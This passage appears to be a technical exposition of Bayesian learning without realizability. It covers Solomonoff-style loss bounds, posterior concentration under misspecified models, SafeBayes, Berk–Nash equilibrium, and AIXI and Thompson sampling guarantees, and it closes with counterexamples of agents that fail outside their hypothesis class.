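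Even in classification, the plain sum of errors can grow without limit, including when the correct label is always 0. This doesn't happen if the predictor doesn't try to predict the inputs. Bauwens and Kuznetsov consider a version of Solomonoff's prior whose hypotheses give probabilities only for the labels and take the inputs as given, as AIXI does with its own actions. The errors then add up to at most 0.69k plus a constant, because the class contains the true labeling rule and the dominance argument applies to the labels alone. The same argument covers noisy labels if some computable rule gives their probabilities. But the designer must specify in advance which bits are inputs and which are labels, whereas a predictor using the ordinary prior has to discover the pattern itself. For the ordinary prior, Bauwens and Kuznetsov's theorems cover only patterns without noise, so they don't answer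 the earlier question about noisy ones.

### Classes too large to combine

The loss bound is finite only for hypotheses with positive weight, and most hypotheses in an uncountable class have zero weight. Ryabko (2019), in *On Asymptotic and Finite-Time Optimality of Bayesian Predictors*, asks when a mixture over an arbitrary class can still match the best possible predictor.

For any predictor, Bayesian or not, there is a mixture of countably many members of the class whose expected loss after n steps exceeds that predictor's by at most 8 log₂ n bits plus a much smaller term, whichever member of the class is the true environment. One bit is 0.69 in the units used so far. After a million steps the main term is about 160 bits, or 0.00016 bits per step. The true environment must be in the class, but it need not have positive weight in the mixture. The theorem shows that a suitable prior exists,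 but not how to find it.

Without realizability, every mixture can fail. Ryabko's counterexample starts with a biased coin, such as one that lands heads one time in three. For every sequence x with about the right frequency of heads, the class contains one hypothesis that gives the coin's probabilities as long as the data match x. After the first mismatch, that hypothesis assigns probability 1 to a third symbol, neither heads nor tails, at every later step, but this symbol never appears.

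When the data are x, the hypothesis built on x loses about 0.92 bits per symbol, as does a predictor that uses the coin's probabilities on every sequence. But a Bayesian mixture must spread its prior over uncountably many hypotheses. At each step, some hypotheses that still have weight have just had their first mismatch with the data, and they cause the mixture to waste probability on the third symbol. Averaged over the coin's typical sequences, this adds at least another 0.92 bits per symbol. The mixture's total loss is therefore at least 1.84 bits per symbol, which is worse than the 1.58 bits from giving all three symbols equal probability.

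Ryabko argues informally that other ways of combining the hypotheses would fail too, because each hypothesis already assigns its own sequence so little probability that the combination cannot lower it any further without failing. A countable class avoids this problem in the long run because the excess loss over each hypothesis stays below a constant. But the constant can be very large. With 2^1000 equally weighted hypotheses, it is 1,000 bits, which allows an excess of one bit per step over the first thousand steps.

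*On the Relation between Realizable and Nonrealizable Cases of the Sequence Prediction* (Ryabko, 2010) considers the uncountable class of processes with finite memory, in which the probabilities for the next symbol depend only on a fixed number of recent symbols. On any data, one predictor does as well as every such process in long-run average loss. No predictor can do the same for all stationary processes, whose statistics stay constant over time. If the true environment is stationary, however, a predictor that Boris Ryabko published in 1988 brings the average error to zero. Competing with a class on arbitrary data can therefore be strictly harder than predicting data that the class generates.

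Based on these results, the 2019 paper recommends enlarging the class until it includes the true process, even if the worst-case average error can then no longer go to zero. The modeler can treat any part of the process that nobody understands as an arbitrary sequence. For repeated bits, the enlarged class would contain every sequence in which each even bit copies the odd bit before it. The hypothesis that each odd bit is a fair coin toss and each even bit copies it achieves the best worst-case loss and predicts every even bit correctly. This is a good way to handle ignorance if the modeler knows which part of the world is regular, but the modeler may not know that.

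### Approximations, other losses and actions

A mixture over a tractable class still has a bound on its loss relative to each hypothesis in that class, but Putnam's construction shows that it cannot compete with every algorithm. Approximating the mixture adds loss. An approximation that gives each actual outcome 1% less probability than the exact mixture loses an extra 0.01 per step, or about 10,000 over a million steps. The theorems about partial patterns apply to Solomonoff's prior, not to its computable approximations.

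The guarantee is also specific to log loss. Suppose half the bits in a sequence are 1s, and one expert picks the correct bit nine times out of ten but always gives its pick a probability of 0.9999. Its few mistakes are penalized so heavily that its loss averages about 0.92 per bit. A second expert always gives 1 a probability of 0.51 and loses about 0.69 per bit. The mixture soon puts nearly all its weight on the second expert. An agent that uses the mixture to guess each bit will then guess 1 every time and be wrong half the time, while the first expert is wrong only a tenth of the time. Hutter's limit for other losses would rule this out, but it assumes that the true environment is in M.

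One remedy is to base the experts' weights on the loss we care about. *Things Bayes can't do* (Ryabko, 2016) describes a standard method from prediction with expert advice, in which an expert's weight falls exponentially with its accumulated loss. The method closely resembles Bayesian updating when used with log loss, but it would favor the first expert if the loss counted wrong guesses instead.

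For an agent that acts, the loss limit is only an on-policy guarantee, because it compares the mixture with its hypotheses on the history that the agent's own actions produced. An agent can stay within this limit at every step and still miss much of the reward it could have earned, as the agent that always pulled the left lever did.

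## How a posterior behaves when every hypothesis is wrong

The limit on log loss applies to an agent's predictions and doesn't determine which hypotheses the agent comes to believe. This matters to anyone who uses the posterior weights to estimate a quantity, identify a cause or judge how confident to be. When no hypothesis is true, the weights usually concentrate on the one that predicts best, which can be a harmless approximation. But the agent can also become certain of something false, and in some proven cases it keeps choosing hypotheses much worse than its best one.

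### The closest hypothesis

Suppose that the observations are independent draws from one fixed distribution μ and that M is finite. Each observation multiplies the odds between two hypotheses by the ratio of the probabilities they gave it. The logarithm of the odds is therefore a sum of n independent terms, plus a constant from the prior, and the law of large numbers gives its approximate size:

ln( w(ν₁ | x) / w(ν₂ | x) ) ≈ n × ( D(ν₂) − D(ν₁) ),

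where D(ν) is the KL divergence between μ and ν for a single observation. If a coin lands heads 60% of the time and the only hypotheses are 0.2 and 0.8, their divergences are about 0.38 and 0.10. After 100 tosses the expected log odds are about 28, or roughly a trillion to one in favor of 0.8, although 0.8 is wrong. *The Bayesian Way* (2025) gives the general statement for finite classes: if every hypothesis has positive prior weight and one is strictly closest to the truth in KL divergence, its posterior weight approaches 1.

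The agent's confidence grows because posterior weights only compare the hypotheses with each other. The weights must add up to 1, and none is reserved for the possibility that every hypothesis is wrong, so a bad hypothesis gains the weight that worse ones lose.

Robert Berk proved an early version of this result in 1966. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, extended it to very large classes, such as the set of all smooth curves. Their theorem still assumes independent data. Its two main conditions are that the prior puts enough weight near the closest hypothesis and that the class is not too rich, measured by the number of regions needed to cover it. Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, show by example that the condition on the prior is not enough by itself.

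Sometimes a wrong assumption does no harm. Kleijn and van der Vaart consider an agent that fits a curve to noisy data and assumes the noise is Gaussian (bell-shaped). Under their conditions, the agent still learns the right curve even if the noise is not Gaussian.

If several hypotheses are equally close to the truth, the posterior concentrates on them as a group but may not settle on any one of them. *The Uniqueness of Exponential Second-Order Expected Utility* (2026) gives an example with four possible outcomes, where only the first two ever happen, each half the time. One hypothesis gives the four outcomes probabilities of 0.4, 0.4, 0.15 and 0.05, and another gives them 0.4, 0.4, 0.05 and 0.15. They disagree only about outcomes that never happen, so data can never change the odds between them.

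### A fair coin and two wrong hypotheses

A posterior can also become extremely confident when two wrong hypotheses fit equally well. *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models* (Grünwald and van Ommen, 2014) describes an agent that watches flips of a fair coin but considers only two hypotheses, that the probability of heads is 0.2 and that it is 0.8. The agent starts with equal weights on both. Each head multiplies the odds in favor of 0.8 by four, and each tail divides them by four. The log odds are therefore a random walk with steps of ln 4, or about 1.39, in either direction.

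A random walk of n steps typically ends about √n steps from its starting point. After 10,000 tosses that is 100 steps, so the natural log of the odds is typically about 139 from zero, which means odds of about 10^60 to one. The probability that one hypothesis leads by at least a million to one is about 93%.

The coin gives the agent no reason to prefer either hypothesis. The walk also returns to zero infinitely often, so the favorite keeps changing, with some extremely long periods of near certainty in between. Before the first toss, the agent's mixture gives heads a probability of 0.5, which is correct. Learning makes its predictions worse, because it then gives heads a probability very close to 0.2 or 0.8 most of the time. This is consistent with the loss bound, because both hypotheses also lose about 0.92 per toss in the long run.

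Grünwald and van Ommen note that the biologist Ziheng Yang called a similar effect the "fair balance paradox." Yang suspected that it explains why Bayesian methods for reconstructing evolutionary trees are often overconfident.

If a coin lands heads 60% of the time, the agent eventually settles on 0.8, but more slowly than if 0.8 were the true probability. After 50 tosses, the evidence still fails to favor 0.8 about one time in ten. If 0.8 were true, this would happen less than one time in 10,000.

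In models with continuous parameters, the posterior can have the right center but the wrong width. *Bayesian inference under model misspecification* (Jewson, 2026) reviews results showing that under standard conditions the posterior approaches a bell curve centered on the parameter values with the least KL divergence, but its width generally doesn't match the actual uncertainty about those values. For example, if an agent estimates an average from measurements with a standard deviation of 2, while all its hypotheses assume a standard deviation of 1, its intervals are half as wide as they should be. Its 95% intervals then contain the true average only about 67% of the time. More data narrows the intervals but leaves that figure at about 67%.

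### Bad classifiers that keep winning

When the conditions of the concentration theorems fail, the posterior can favor poor hypotheses. Grünwald and Langford proved this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* for classifiers, which are rules that sort examples into two classes. They constructed a problem in which each example has an infinite list of yes-or-no features and each classifier reports one of them.

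In one version, classifier 0 errs on a random 20% of the examples. The other classifiers are all correct on the 40% of examples that are easy. On the 60% that are hard, each guesses at random, independently of the others, so each errs on 30% of the examples overall.

Bayes' rule needs probabilities, so Grünwald and Langford use a standard method to convert each classifier into a set of hypotheses. In each hypothesis, the classifier errs at the same rate on every example, and the agent has a prior over that rate. The assumption of a constant rate is false here, because an example's features reveal how likely each classifier is to be wrong about it. The hypothesis with the least KL divergence from the true distribution is that classifier 0 errs 20% of the time. If that hypothesis were exactly true, the agent would converge on it.

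Among the first 1,000 examples, about 600 are hard. A given bad classifier gets all the hard ones right with probability 2^-600, but there are infinitely many bad classifiers, so one of the first 2^600 or so has probably made no mistakes. The theorem covers priors that fall off slowly, giving the kth classifier a weight of roughly 1/k, so the prior penalty for this error-free classifier is only about 600 bits. Classifier 0 has a negligible prior penalty, but it has made about 200 mistakes, which give it a log loss of about 722 bits. The difference is about 122 bits, so the error-free classifier's posterior weight is about 2^122 times that of classifier 0.

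The lucky classifier soon gets new hard examples wrong, but by then another bad classifier has a perfect record on the longer list. Bad classifiers therefore keep outweighing classifier 0 in the posterior, however much data the agent sees. The agent's error rate stays near 30%, even if classifier 0, whose error rate is 20%, starts with 99% of the prior weight. Averaging over the posterior doesn't help either, because Grünwald and Langford can make the bad classifiers wrong slightly more than half the time on hard examples, so that a weighted vote among them is also wrong.

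When the best classifier errs 20% of the time, the construction can push the agent's error rate to almost 36%, the largest gap it can produce. The agent's error rate also has an upper limit, because each wrong guess adds at least one bit to its mixture's log loss. If the best classifier errs 5% of the time, the agent's long-run average error rate cannot exceed about 29%.

The failure depends on the prior and on having infinitely many classifiers. With a finite set, the posterior would concentrate on classifier 0. Expanding the class to include every mixture of its hypotheses would also restore convergence in KL divergence, but Grünwald and Langford point out that the closest mixture may classify worse than classifier 0.

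A simple non-Bayesian rule avoids the problem. It chooses the classifier with the lowest sum of observed error rate and a penalty, √( (ln(1/P) + ln m) / 2m ), where P is the classifier's prior weight and m is the number of examples. After 1,000 examples, the lucky classifier has an error rate of 0 and a penalty of about 0.46. If classifier 0 began with half the prior weight, it has an error rate of 0.20 and a penalty of about 0.06, so the rule chooses it, with a total of 0.26. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule always approaches the lowest error rate in the class, which shows that the data contained enough information to choose well.

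### Linear regression with points that fit too well

Grünwald and Langford acknowledge that their example is artificial. Grünwald and van Ommen later found similar behavior in linear regression, one of the most common tools in statistics. Their agent predicts a number from up to 50 input variables. Its hypotheses are linear formulas with different numbers of inputs, all of which assume Gaussian noise with the same variance at every data point.

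In the true environment, the output depends on only four of the inputs. A fair coin toss decides whether each data point is noisy or easy. Noisy points follow the correct formula with noise of variance 1/20. Easy points have all inputs and the output exactly zero, so they lie exactly on the line the agent should learn. The class contains the correct formula, and the model's only error is to assume constant noise.

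In simulations averaged over 30 runs, the agent put most of its posterior weight on models with far too many inputs. For roughly the first 100 data points, its squared prediction error was about three times that of the best model, and it expected its errors to be smaller than they were. The agent eventually recovered, but it needed many more data points when the models could use up to 100 inputs instead of 50. When the data had constant noise, the same agent did very well, and allowing more inputs made no visible difference.

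This happens because a mixture can predict better than any of its members. Here, the mixture combined many complicated formulas and predicted the easy points with a very narrow spread. This lowered log loss on the easy points by more than the bad formulas raised it on the others. The agent therefore had lower log loss than the best single hypothesis, even though its estimates were poor.

Grünwald and van Ommen call this effect hypercompression and show that it would be nearly impossible if the model were right. If a hypothesis ν generated the data, the expected value of ξ(x)/ν(x) would be at most 1, so the probability that the mixture beats ν by K nats or more would be at most e^-K. In one run, the mixture led the best hypothesis by more than 30 nats after about 90 data points, which has a probability of less than one in 10^13 under that hypothesis. A large lead over every hypothesis is therefore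 evidence that the class is wrong. But a wrong class doesn't always produce such a lead, as with the fair coin, where the mixture never does better than the leading hypothesis.

The experiments show what can happen with a standard model. Grünwald and van Ommen chose the data to cause trouble, and they say further study is needed to learn whether real data have the same effect.

### Learning more slowly

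The repair they propose is to give the data less influence. A learning rate η between 0 and 1 changes the posterior to

w(ν | x) ∝ w(ν) ν(x)^η,

where ∝ means that the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and with η = 0 the agent never learns anything. In the classification example, a rate of 1/2 reduces the cost of classifier 0's mistakes from 722 bits to 361. The lucky classifier still has its handicap of about 600 bits, so classifier 0 now wins.

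The right learning rate depends on the unknown truth. Grünwald and van Ommen's SafeBayes method tries a range of rates on past data. For each rate, it adds up the average log loss of predicting each outcome with a single hypothesis drawn at random from the posterior, and it chooses the rate with the lowest total. Because the method scores hypotheses individually, good predictions from the mixture can't make up for bad predictions from the hypotheses in it. Choosing the rate by the log loss of the mixture, as a standard Bayesian would, tends to give a rate close to 1 and doesn't solve the problem.

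SafeBayes worked well in the regression experiments. With a wrong model, it needed about twice as much data to reach the same accuracy as with a correct one, as expected when half the points carry almost no information. In a related experiment with polynomial curves, it chose a learning rate of about 0.4. When the model was correct, SafeBayes usually did slightly worse than ordinary Bayesian updating.

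The proof behind the method covers less than these experiments might suggest. It assumes independent data and a fixed limit on how much the probabilities given by any two hypotheses can differ, which the Gaussian models in the experiments do not satisfy. It also applies to an average of all the posteriors so far, not to the latest one. It guarantees only the hypothesis with the least KL divergence, which is useful when that hypothesis is also best for the task. That holds for squared error in these linear models, but not for every task.

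No learning rate can add a missing hypothesis. With the fair coin, a fixed rate of 0.4 reduces the typical log odds after 10,000 tosses from 139 to 55, which still means overwhelming confidence in a false hypothesis. Jewson adds that a single rate generally can't correct the posterior's width for all parameters at once. Some newer methods adjust the width in each direction separately, and others replace log loss with a different measure of fit.

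### Data that depend on the past

An agent's observations are rarely independent draws. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, tried to extend the concentration result to sequences with complicated dependence. Each hypothesis ν has a divergence rate h(ν), the long-run average KL divergence per time step. The main condition is that, with probability 1,

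(1/t) ln( ν(x) / μ(x) ) → −h(ν)

as the length t of the history x grows. In other words, the evidence against each hypothesis must build up at a steady long-run rate. Shalizi's theorem states that the posterior weight of any set of hypotheses then goes to zero if their divergence rates all stay above the minimum by some fixed margin.

The requirement of a steady rate is an ergodicity condition. In an ergodic process, long-run averages settle to the same values on almost every run. The theorem also requires that the prior not give too much weight to hypotheses whose evidence settles very slowly. Otherwise, at every step, some hypothesis that had memorized the data so far could be in the lead, like the lucky classifiers.

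Shalizi's example is a random sequence in which 1s always come in blocks of even length. Each hypothesis predicts the next symbol from a fixed number of recent ones. None is exactly right, because a block of 1s can outgrow any fixed memory, and then the remembered symbols don't show whether its length so far is odd or even. But hypotheses with longer memories come arbitrarily close. According to the theorem, the posterior moves toward them and the agent's prediction errors shrink to zero.

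Mildner (2026), in *Asymptotics of Gibbs Posterior Measures on Infinite-Dimensional Hypothesis Spaces*, reports that Shalizi's (2009) theory is incorrect and gives an explicit counterexample to the theorem about how fast the posterior concentrates. The 2009 theorems as published are therefore not a sound basis for a safety argument. Mildner proves new concentration results for dependent data and misspecified classes, including classes with no single closest hypothesis. These results still require each hypothesis's expected loss per step, relative to the truth, to approach a limit.

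A simple sequence violates this condition: 1 head, 2 tails, 4 heads, 8 tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before. Suppose the agent believes it is watching a coin with an unknown fixed bias and uses Laplace's rule, which estimates the probability of heads as (heads + 1) / (tosses + 2). After the run of 16 heads, it has seen 21 heads in 31 tosses and gives heads a probability of 22/33, or 2/3. The next 32 tosses are all tails. Before each of the first 11, the agent considers tails less likely than heads. By the end of the run it gives tails a probability of about 2/3, but the next 64 tosses are all heads.

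This pattern continues forever, and the agent becomes increasingly confident. After about a million tosses, nearly all of its posterior weight is on biases within 0.002 of 1/3, and after another million, nearly all is within 0.002 of 2/3. No single bias remains the closest to the data. For example, the average loss of the hypothesis that heads has a probability of 2/3 keeps swinging between about 0.64 and 0.87.

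Shalizi and Mildner also exclude the case where every hypothesis has an infinite divergence rate. *Rates of Convergence of Generalised Variational Inference Posteriors under Prior Misspecification* (2025) calls such a prior severely misspecified and notes that earlier consistency results all fail for it. One example is an agent with finitely many hypotheses, all deterministic and all wrong. Once each has made a false prediction, all have zero weight, and Bayes' rule requires dividing zero by zero.

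### What the agent can get wrong

Demski and Garrabrant list several problems that can arise without realizability. The agent's probabilities may be uncalibrated, its estimates of simple quantities and of latent variables (quantities it infers but never observes) may be arbitrarily bad, and it may identify the wrong causal structure.

An agent is calibrated if the events it gives a probability of, say, 80% happen about 80% of the time. The agent with two wrong hypotheses about a fair coin is not calibrated, because it usually gives one side a probability of about 80% and that side comes up half the time.

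An agent's estimates can be far off even when the KL divergence is small. Suppose a machine pays $0 or $1 with equal probability, so the average payment is $0.50. One hypothesis gives these payments probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The other gives each of them 0.49 and leaves 0.02 for a $1,000 payment that never happens. The second hypothesis has a divergence of only 0.02 from the truth, compared with 0.51 for the first, so the agent becomes certain of it and estimates the average payment at $20.49. If the hypothesis predicted $1 million instead of $1,000, the divergence would be the same but the estimate would be about $20,000. Limiting the payments limits this error. If they had to be between $0 and $1, for example, a divergence of 0.02 would keep the estimated average within about $0.10 of the truth.

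*Brittleness of Bayesian Inference Under Finite Information in a Continuous World* (Owhadi, Scovel and Sullivan, 2018) shows that tiny changes to the hypotheses can also ruin an estimate. In one example, an agent observes a quantity between 0 and 1 once, at 0.5, and estimates its mean as 0.5. Cutting a narrow gap around 0.5 in nearly all of the agent's hypotheses makes them give the observed value almost no probability. If the gap is narrow enough, no event's probability changes by more than a negligible amount. But the observation now favors the few unchanged hypotheses, all of which have means close to 1, and the estimate jumps to nearly 1.

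One objection is that only someone who already knew the data could put the gap in the right place. Owhadi and colleagues reply that worst-case studies of priors always let the prior depend on the data. Their result rules out a general guarantee that nearly correct hypotheses lead to nearly correct conclusions, but it doesn't show that ordinary models fail this way.

Latent variables raise a similar problem. Suppose an agent infers the temperature of a room from two thermometers, each with random errors of about one degree. One reads two degrees too high on average, but every hypothesis assumes that both are right on average. The agent's estimate converges to one degree above the true temperature. After 5,000 pairs of readings, its posterior has a standard deviation of only 0.01 degrees, so the agent is practically certain of a wrong answer. The steady two-degree difference between the thermometers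 is evidence of the mistake, but no hypothesis in the class can account for it.

Causal mistakes can be harder to detect. A falling barometer often precedes a storm because low air pressure causes both. If an agent's only hypotheses are that barometers cause storms and that the two are unrelated, the data will strongly favor the first. The agent's forecasts may be excellent as long as it only observes. The error matters once the agent takes actions that affect its data, such as adjusting the barometer to prevent a storm.

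## Why acting is harder than predicting when every hypothesis is wrong

An agent that adjusts a barometer to prevent a storm relies on a prediction it has never tested against data, and every choice of action has this problem to some degree. The agent predicts the reward from each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted reward, but it then sees the result of that action only. Its choice therefore depends partly on off-policy predictions, which the bound on log loss doesn't cover.

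An agent that overrates an action usually tries it and discovers the error, but an agent that underrates an action may never try it, so the error can last forever. This happened to the agent that always pulled the left lever, even though one of its hypotheses was true.

When no hypothesis is true, an agent can also keep overrating actions. Leike shows that an agent's error about the value of its own policy is at most the largest difference, over all future events, between the mixture's probability and the true one. Merging would shrink that difference to zero, but merging is not guaranteed without realizability, so the agent may keep expecting rewards that never come.

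### How actions select the data

*Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (Esponda, Pouzo and Yamamoto, 2019) gives a small example that can be described as a series of bets on a light. In each round, the agent bets that the light will come on or that it will stay off, and a correct bet pays 1. The light comes on with probability 1/4 if the agent bets on "on" and 3/4 if it bets on "off," so either bet wins only a quarter of the time. But every hypothesis in the agent's class gives the light a fixed probability of coming on, whatever the bet.

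While the agent bets on "off," the light comes on in about three rounds out of four. The agent's estimate rises past 1/2, and it switches to "on." The light then mostly stays off, the estimate falls, and the agent switches back. The agent never settles on one bet, but Esponda and colleagues prove that the share of each bet approaches one half. The agent's estimate also approaches 1/2, so it expects to win half of its bets but keeps winning only a quarter.

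So far the error doesn't reduce the agent's reward, because the two bets are equally bad. Now suppose the agent can also decline to bet and receive 0.4. It always estimates that at least one of the bets has a chance of winning of at least one half, so it never declines. It earns 0.25 per round when it could have earned 0.4. Its predictions still satisfy the loss bound, because its prediction loss is about 0.69 per round, the same as its best hypothesis's. More exploration would not help, since no hypothesis allows the bet to affect the light.

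### Berk–Nash equilibrium

When an agent acts, the KL divergence that determines which hypotheses its posterior favors depends on how often it takes each action:

D(σ, ν) = Σ σ(a) D_a(ν), where the sum runs over every action a.

Here σ(a) is the share of steps on which the agent takes action a, and D_a(ν) is the KL divergence between the true probabilities of what follows a and those that ν gives.

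Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, use this quantity to describe where a misspecified learner can settle. For a single agent, a Berk–Nash equilibrium is a set of shares σ for which some belief meets two conditions:

- Every action the agent uses has the highest expected reward under the belief.
- The belief gives weight only to hypotheses that minimize D(σ, ν).

At equilibrium, the agent's actions produce the data that support its belief, and the belief makes those actions look best. An action with a share of zero drops out of the sum, so the data place no limit on how wrong the agent can be about it. In the bet on the light, the agent at equilibrium makes each of the two bets half the time and believes that the light comes on half the time.

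Esponda and Pouzo prove that an equilibrium always exists under their conditions, and that if behavior converges, it converges to an equilibrium. Behavior need not converge to a single action. In their example, a seller can charge a price of 2 or 10. Average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so the low price brings in 68 and the high price 20. The seller assumes that demand follows a straight line, which is harmless with two prices, but also that each extra unit of price reduces sales by between 3 and 3.5, when the true figure is 4.

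If the seller always charges 10, every hypothesis that fits the data predicts at least 26 sales at a price of 2, so the low price looks much better. If the seller always charges 2, the best-fitting hypothesis predicts 10 sales at a price of 10, for revenue of 100, so the high price looks better. In the only equilibrium, the seller charges 2 in 35 periods out of 36. Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, studied a special case of this problem in which the seller never settles on one price.

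Despite this mistake, the seller earns about 66.7 per period in equilibrium, only 2% less than the best possible 68. In another of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, a false model causes no loss. A worker faces a tax rate that rises with income but believes that each extra dollar is taxed at the same rate. The worker's estimate of that rate is right on average at the chosen level of effort, so the effort is optimal. If the worker instead believes that tax is a fixed proportion of total income, the estimate is too low and the worker puts in too much effort. Whether a false model leads to bad actions depends on which feature of the world it distorts.

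Even the fraction of time an agent spends on each action may never settle. Esponda and colleagues describe an agent with three actions, each of which pushes the observations in a different direction, though the agent believes its actions have no influence. The data from each action make the next one look best, so the agent cycles through all three. Because its belief reflects its whole history, it has to take each action for longer than the one before until its belief shifts enough for it to switch. In the only equilibrium, the agent takes each action a third of the time, and its behavior converges to that equilibrium with probability zero.

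Later work found conditions that rule out such cycles. Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) prove convergence for problems with continuous actions and states in which a single number summarizes the agent's beliefs. According to the survey *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022), the stable outcomes of many misspecified learning processes are Berk–Nash equilibria or a subset of them. *Robust Comparative Statics with Misspecified Bayesian Learning* (2024) uses a version of this equilibrium for environments in which actions also change the state, and weights the divergence by how often each state and action occur together. These results identify where behavior can settle, but they give no general bound on how much reward the agent loses there.

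### What the theorems for AIXI and Thompson sampling assume

Proving that a Bayesian agent acts well is hard even when its model class contains the true environment. AIXI earns the highest expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from its prior, but Demski and Garrabrant point out that this is essentially AIXI's definition. Hutter proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some.

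Leike shows that every policy has this second property when the class contains all computable environments, so the property can't help choose between policies. If a rival policy seems to beat a given one, the two must act differently after some history. Some computable environment reproduces that history, then gives a reward of 1 forever if the agent takes the given policy's action and 0 forever otherwise, so the rival does worse in that environment.

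AIXI's behavior also depends heavily on its prior. Leike's "dogmatic prior" can make AIXI follow any computable policy, such as always pulling the left lever. For each environment in the class, the construction adds a copy that behaves identically while the agent follows the chosen policy, but gives zero reward forever after the first deviation. The copies get 99% of the prior weight, so if the best possible future is worth 1, the agent expects at most 0.01 from deviating. It keeps following the policy as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and while it follows the policy, no observation can distinguish the copies from the originals.

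The true environment still has at least 1% of its former weight, so realizability holds and the upper bound on log loss rises by at most ln 100, or about 4.6. A change that makes almost no difference to prediction can therefore determine what the agent does. Leike designed this prior to make AIXI act badly, and a designer would be unlikely to choose it by accident. But AIXI's definition allows it, so any proof that AIXI acts well needs a further assumption about the prior.

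Thompson sampling, a different way of choosing actions, has a stronger guarantee. The agent draws one hypothesis at random according to the posterior weights and follows the best policy for that hypothesis. It does this for long enough to cover nearly all of its discounted future reward, then draws again. Leike proves that this agent is asymptotically optimal for every environment in a countable class, meaning that the expected difference between the value of its policy and the best value available from its current position goes to zero. Bayes-optimal agents such as AIXI lack this property in general, because they can stop exploring too early.

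Realizability, the assumption that the true environment μ is in M, keeps the posterior weight of μ, w(μ)μ(x)/ξ(x), from falling to zero. Under this assumption, the ratio ξ(x)/μ(x) has an expected value of at most 1 at every step and converges to a finite number with probability 1, so the weight stays above some positive level on almost every run. The agent therefore keeps drawing the true hypothesis and acting on it, which tests actions that its other hypotheses underrate.

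When the model class is misspecified, a Thompson sampler has no true hypothesis to draw. In the bet on the light, it draws a fixed probability for the light and places whichever bet that probability favors, so it too would never accept the sure 0.4. Demski and Garrabrant say that nobody knows whether AIXI performs well without realizability.

### Traps

Asymptotic optimality compares the agent with the best policy from its current position onward, so an agent that has already ruined its prospects can satisfy it. Regret is stricter because it compares the agent's total reward with what the best policy for the environment would have earned from the start.

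A standard pair of environments shows why low regret is sometimes impossible. In the first, taking action X on the first move leads to Heaven, where every later reward is 1, and any other action leads to Hell, where every later reward is 0. In the second, X leads to Hell and any other action leads to Heaven. If the agent takes X with probability p, it loses on average a fraction 1 − p of the possible reward in the first environment and a fraction p in the second. At least one of these fractions is one half or more, whatever the policy. A Bayesian agent will take the action that its prior favors, and if the prior is wrong, the agent can't recover the lost reward by learning which environment it is in.

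The first move in this example is a trap, an action whose bad consequences cannot be undone. This problem is separate from misspecification, because the agent's class contains both environments and one of them is true. Thompson sampling meets its guarantee even in Hell, because all policies are equally good there. To bound regret, Leike also assumes that the agent can recover from its mistakes. Given this and some conditions on how the agent discounts the future, Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero, but the result still requires realizability.

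Learning theory usually excludes traps in a similar way. Suppose an agent values a reward t steps ahead at γ^t times an immediate one, where γ is slightly less than 1. A class is learnable if the agent has a policy for each γ such that, in every environment in the class, its average regret goes to zero as γ approaches 1. A more patient agent can explore more, so a class is learnable if no mistake in a short period loses too much reward in the long run.

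### Low regret on every hypothesis, failure outside the class

No theorem guarantees that a policy that does well in every environment in a broad class will also cope with environments just outside it. David Matolcsi explains why in *A Very Non-Technical Introduction to Infra-Bayesianism*, and has constructed several counterexamples.

The simplest counterexample uses bandits, environments in which the probability of each observation depends only on the current action. Action X has a loss of 0 and action Y has a loss of 1, whatever the agent observes, so the agent should always choose X. Suppose the agent's policy is to play Y as long as the observations have followed the pattern 0, 1, 0, 1 and so on, and to play X forever after the first break in the pattern.

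This policy does very well in every bandit environment. If 0 and 1 are equally likely, the pattern survives each further step with probability 1/2, so the agent plays Y an expected 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 2 times. The expected total is highest when 1 has a probability of about 0.27 under Y, but it is still less than 2.2 over the agent's whole life. The average regret therefore goes to zero for every hypothesis. But if the real environment alternates between 0 and 1, the agent loses 1 at every step forever.

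The policy can be changed to tolerate a little noise in the environment. It could play Y whenever, after n observations, the numbers of 0s and 1s differ by at most √n and at most √n observations repeat the one before. After 10,000 observations, this rule allows up to 100 repetitions, but a long history that meets both conditions is still extremely unlikely in any bandit environment.

A larger class removes this failure but allows others. A machine with two internal states can produce the alternating sequence, so a policy with low regret on all finite-state machines has to handle it. Matolcsi then uses a sequence whose bits are 1 at square-free positions, those not divisible by 4, 9, 16 or any other square above 1, and 0 elsewhere. No finite-state machine is likely to produce this sequence for long. An agent whose task is to guess the next bit could therefore have low regret on every hypothesis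 and still guess wrongly at every step, even though every fourth bit is 0.

These policies are contrived. Matolcsi concedes that there is no clear reason for a policy to have such a flaw, and that a real failure probably wouldn't look like this. The examples refute a general guarantee, but they don't show that a trained agent would misbehave. They are still more worrying than a flaw triggered by one random string. A real environment is unlikely to produce that string, but a regular sequence such as the square-free numbers can arise naturally even if it is almost impossible under every hypothesis in the class.

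### A Bayes-optimal agent that obeys false promises

A Bayes-optimal policy has the highest expected reward under the agent's prior, which is a much stronger requirement than low regret. Bayes-optimality rules out the alternating failure as long as some hypothesis gives every history a positive probability. Playing Y in that example lowers the reward by 1 and brings no benefit under any hypothesis, so replacing Y with X always improves the policy. The argument fails if the agent thinks its actions might affect what happens later.

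In the second counterexample, Y again carries a penalty of 1 and X carries none, but now each observation of 1 also carries a penalty of 10. The agent's actions don't actually affect the observations, so it should always play X. But some of its hypotheses imply that playing Y makes 0s more likely. The agent experiments and finds no connection. Then it notices that the observations spell out a repeated message in Morse code, saying that its actions have made no difference so far, but that if it plays Y until step 1,000, it will receive 1,000 observations of 0. The agent obeys, but the promised run of 0s doesn't come. The observations then spell out an apology for the lie and the same offer for step 10,000, and the figure rises tenfold with each later message.

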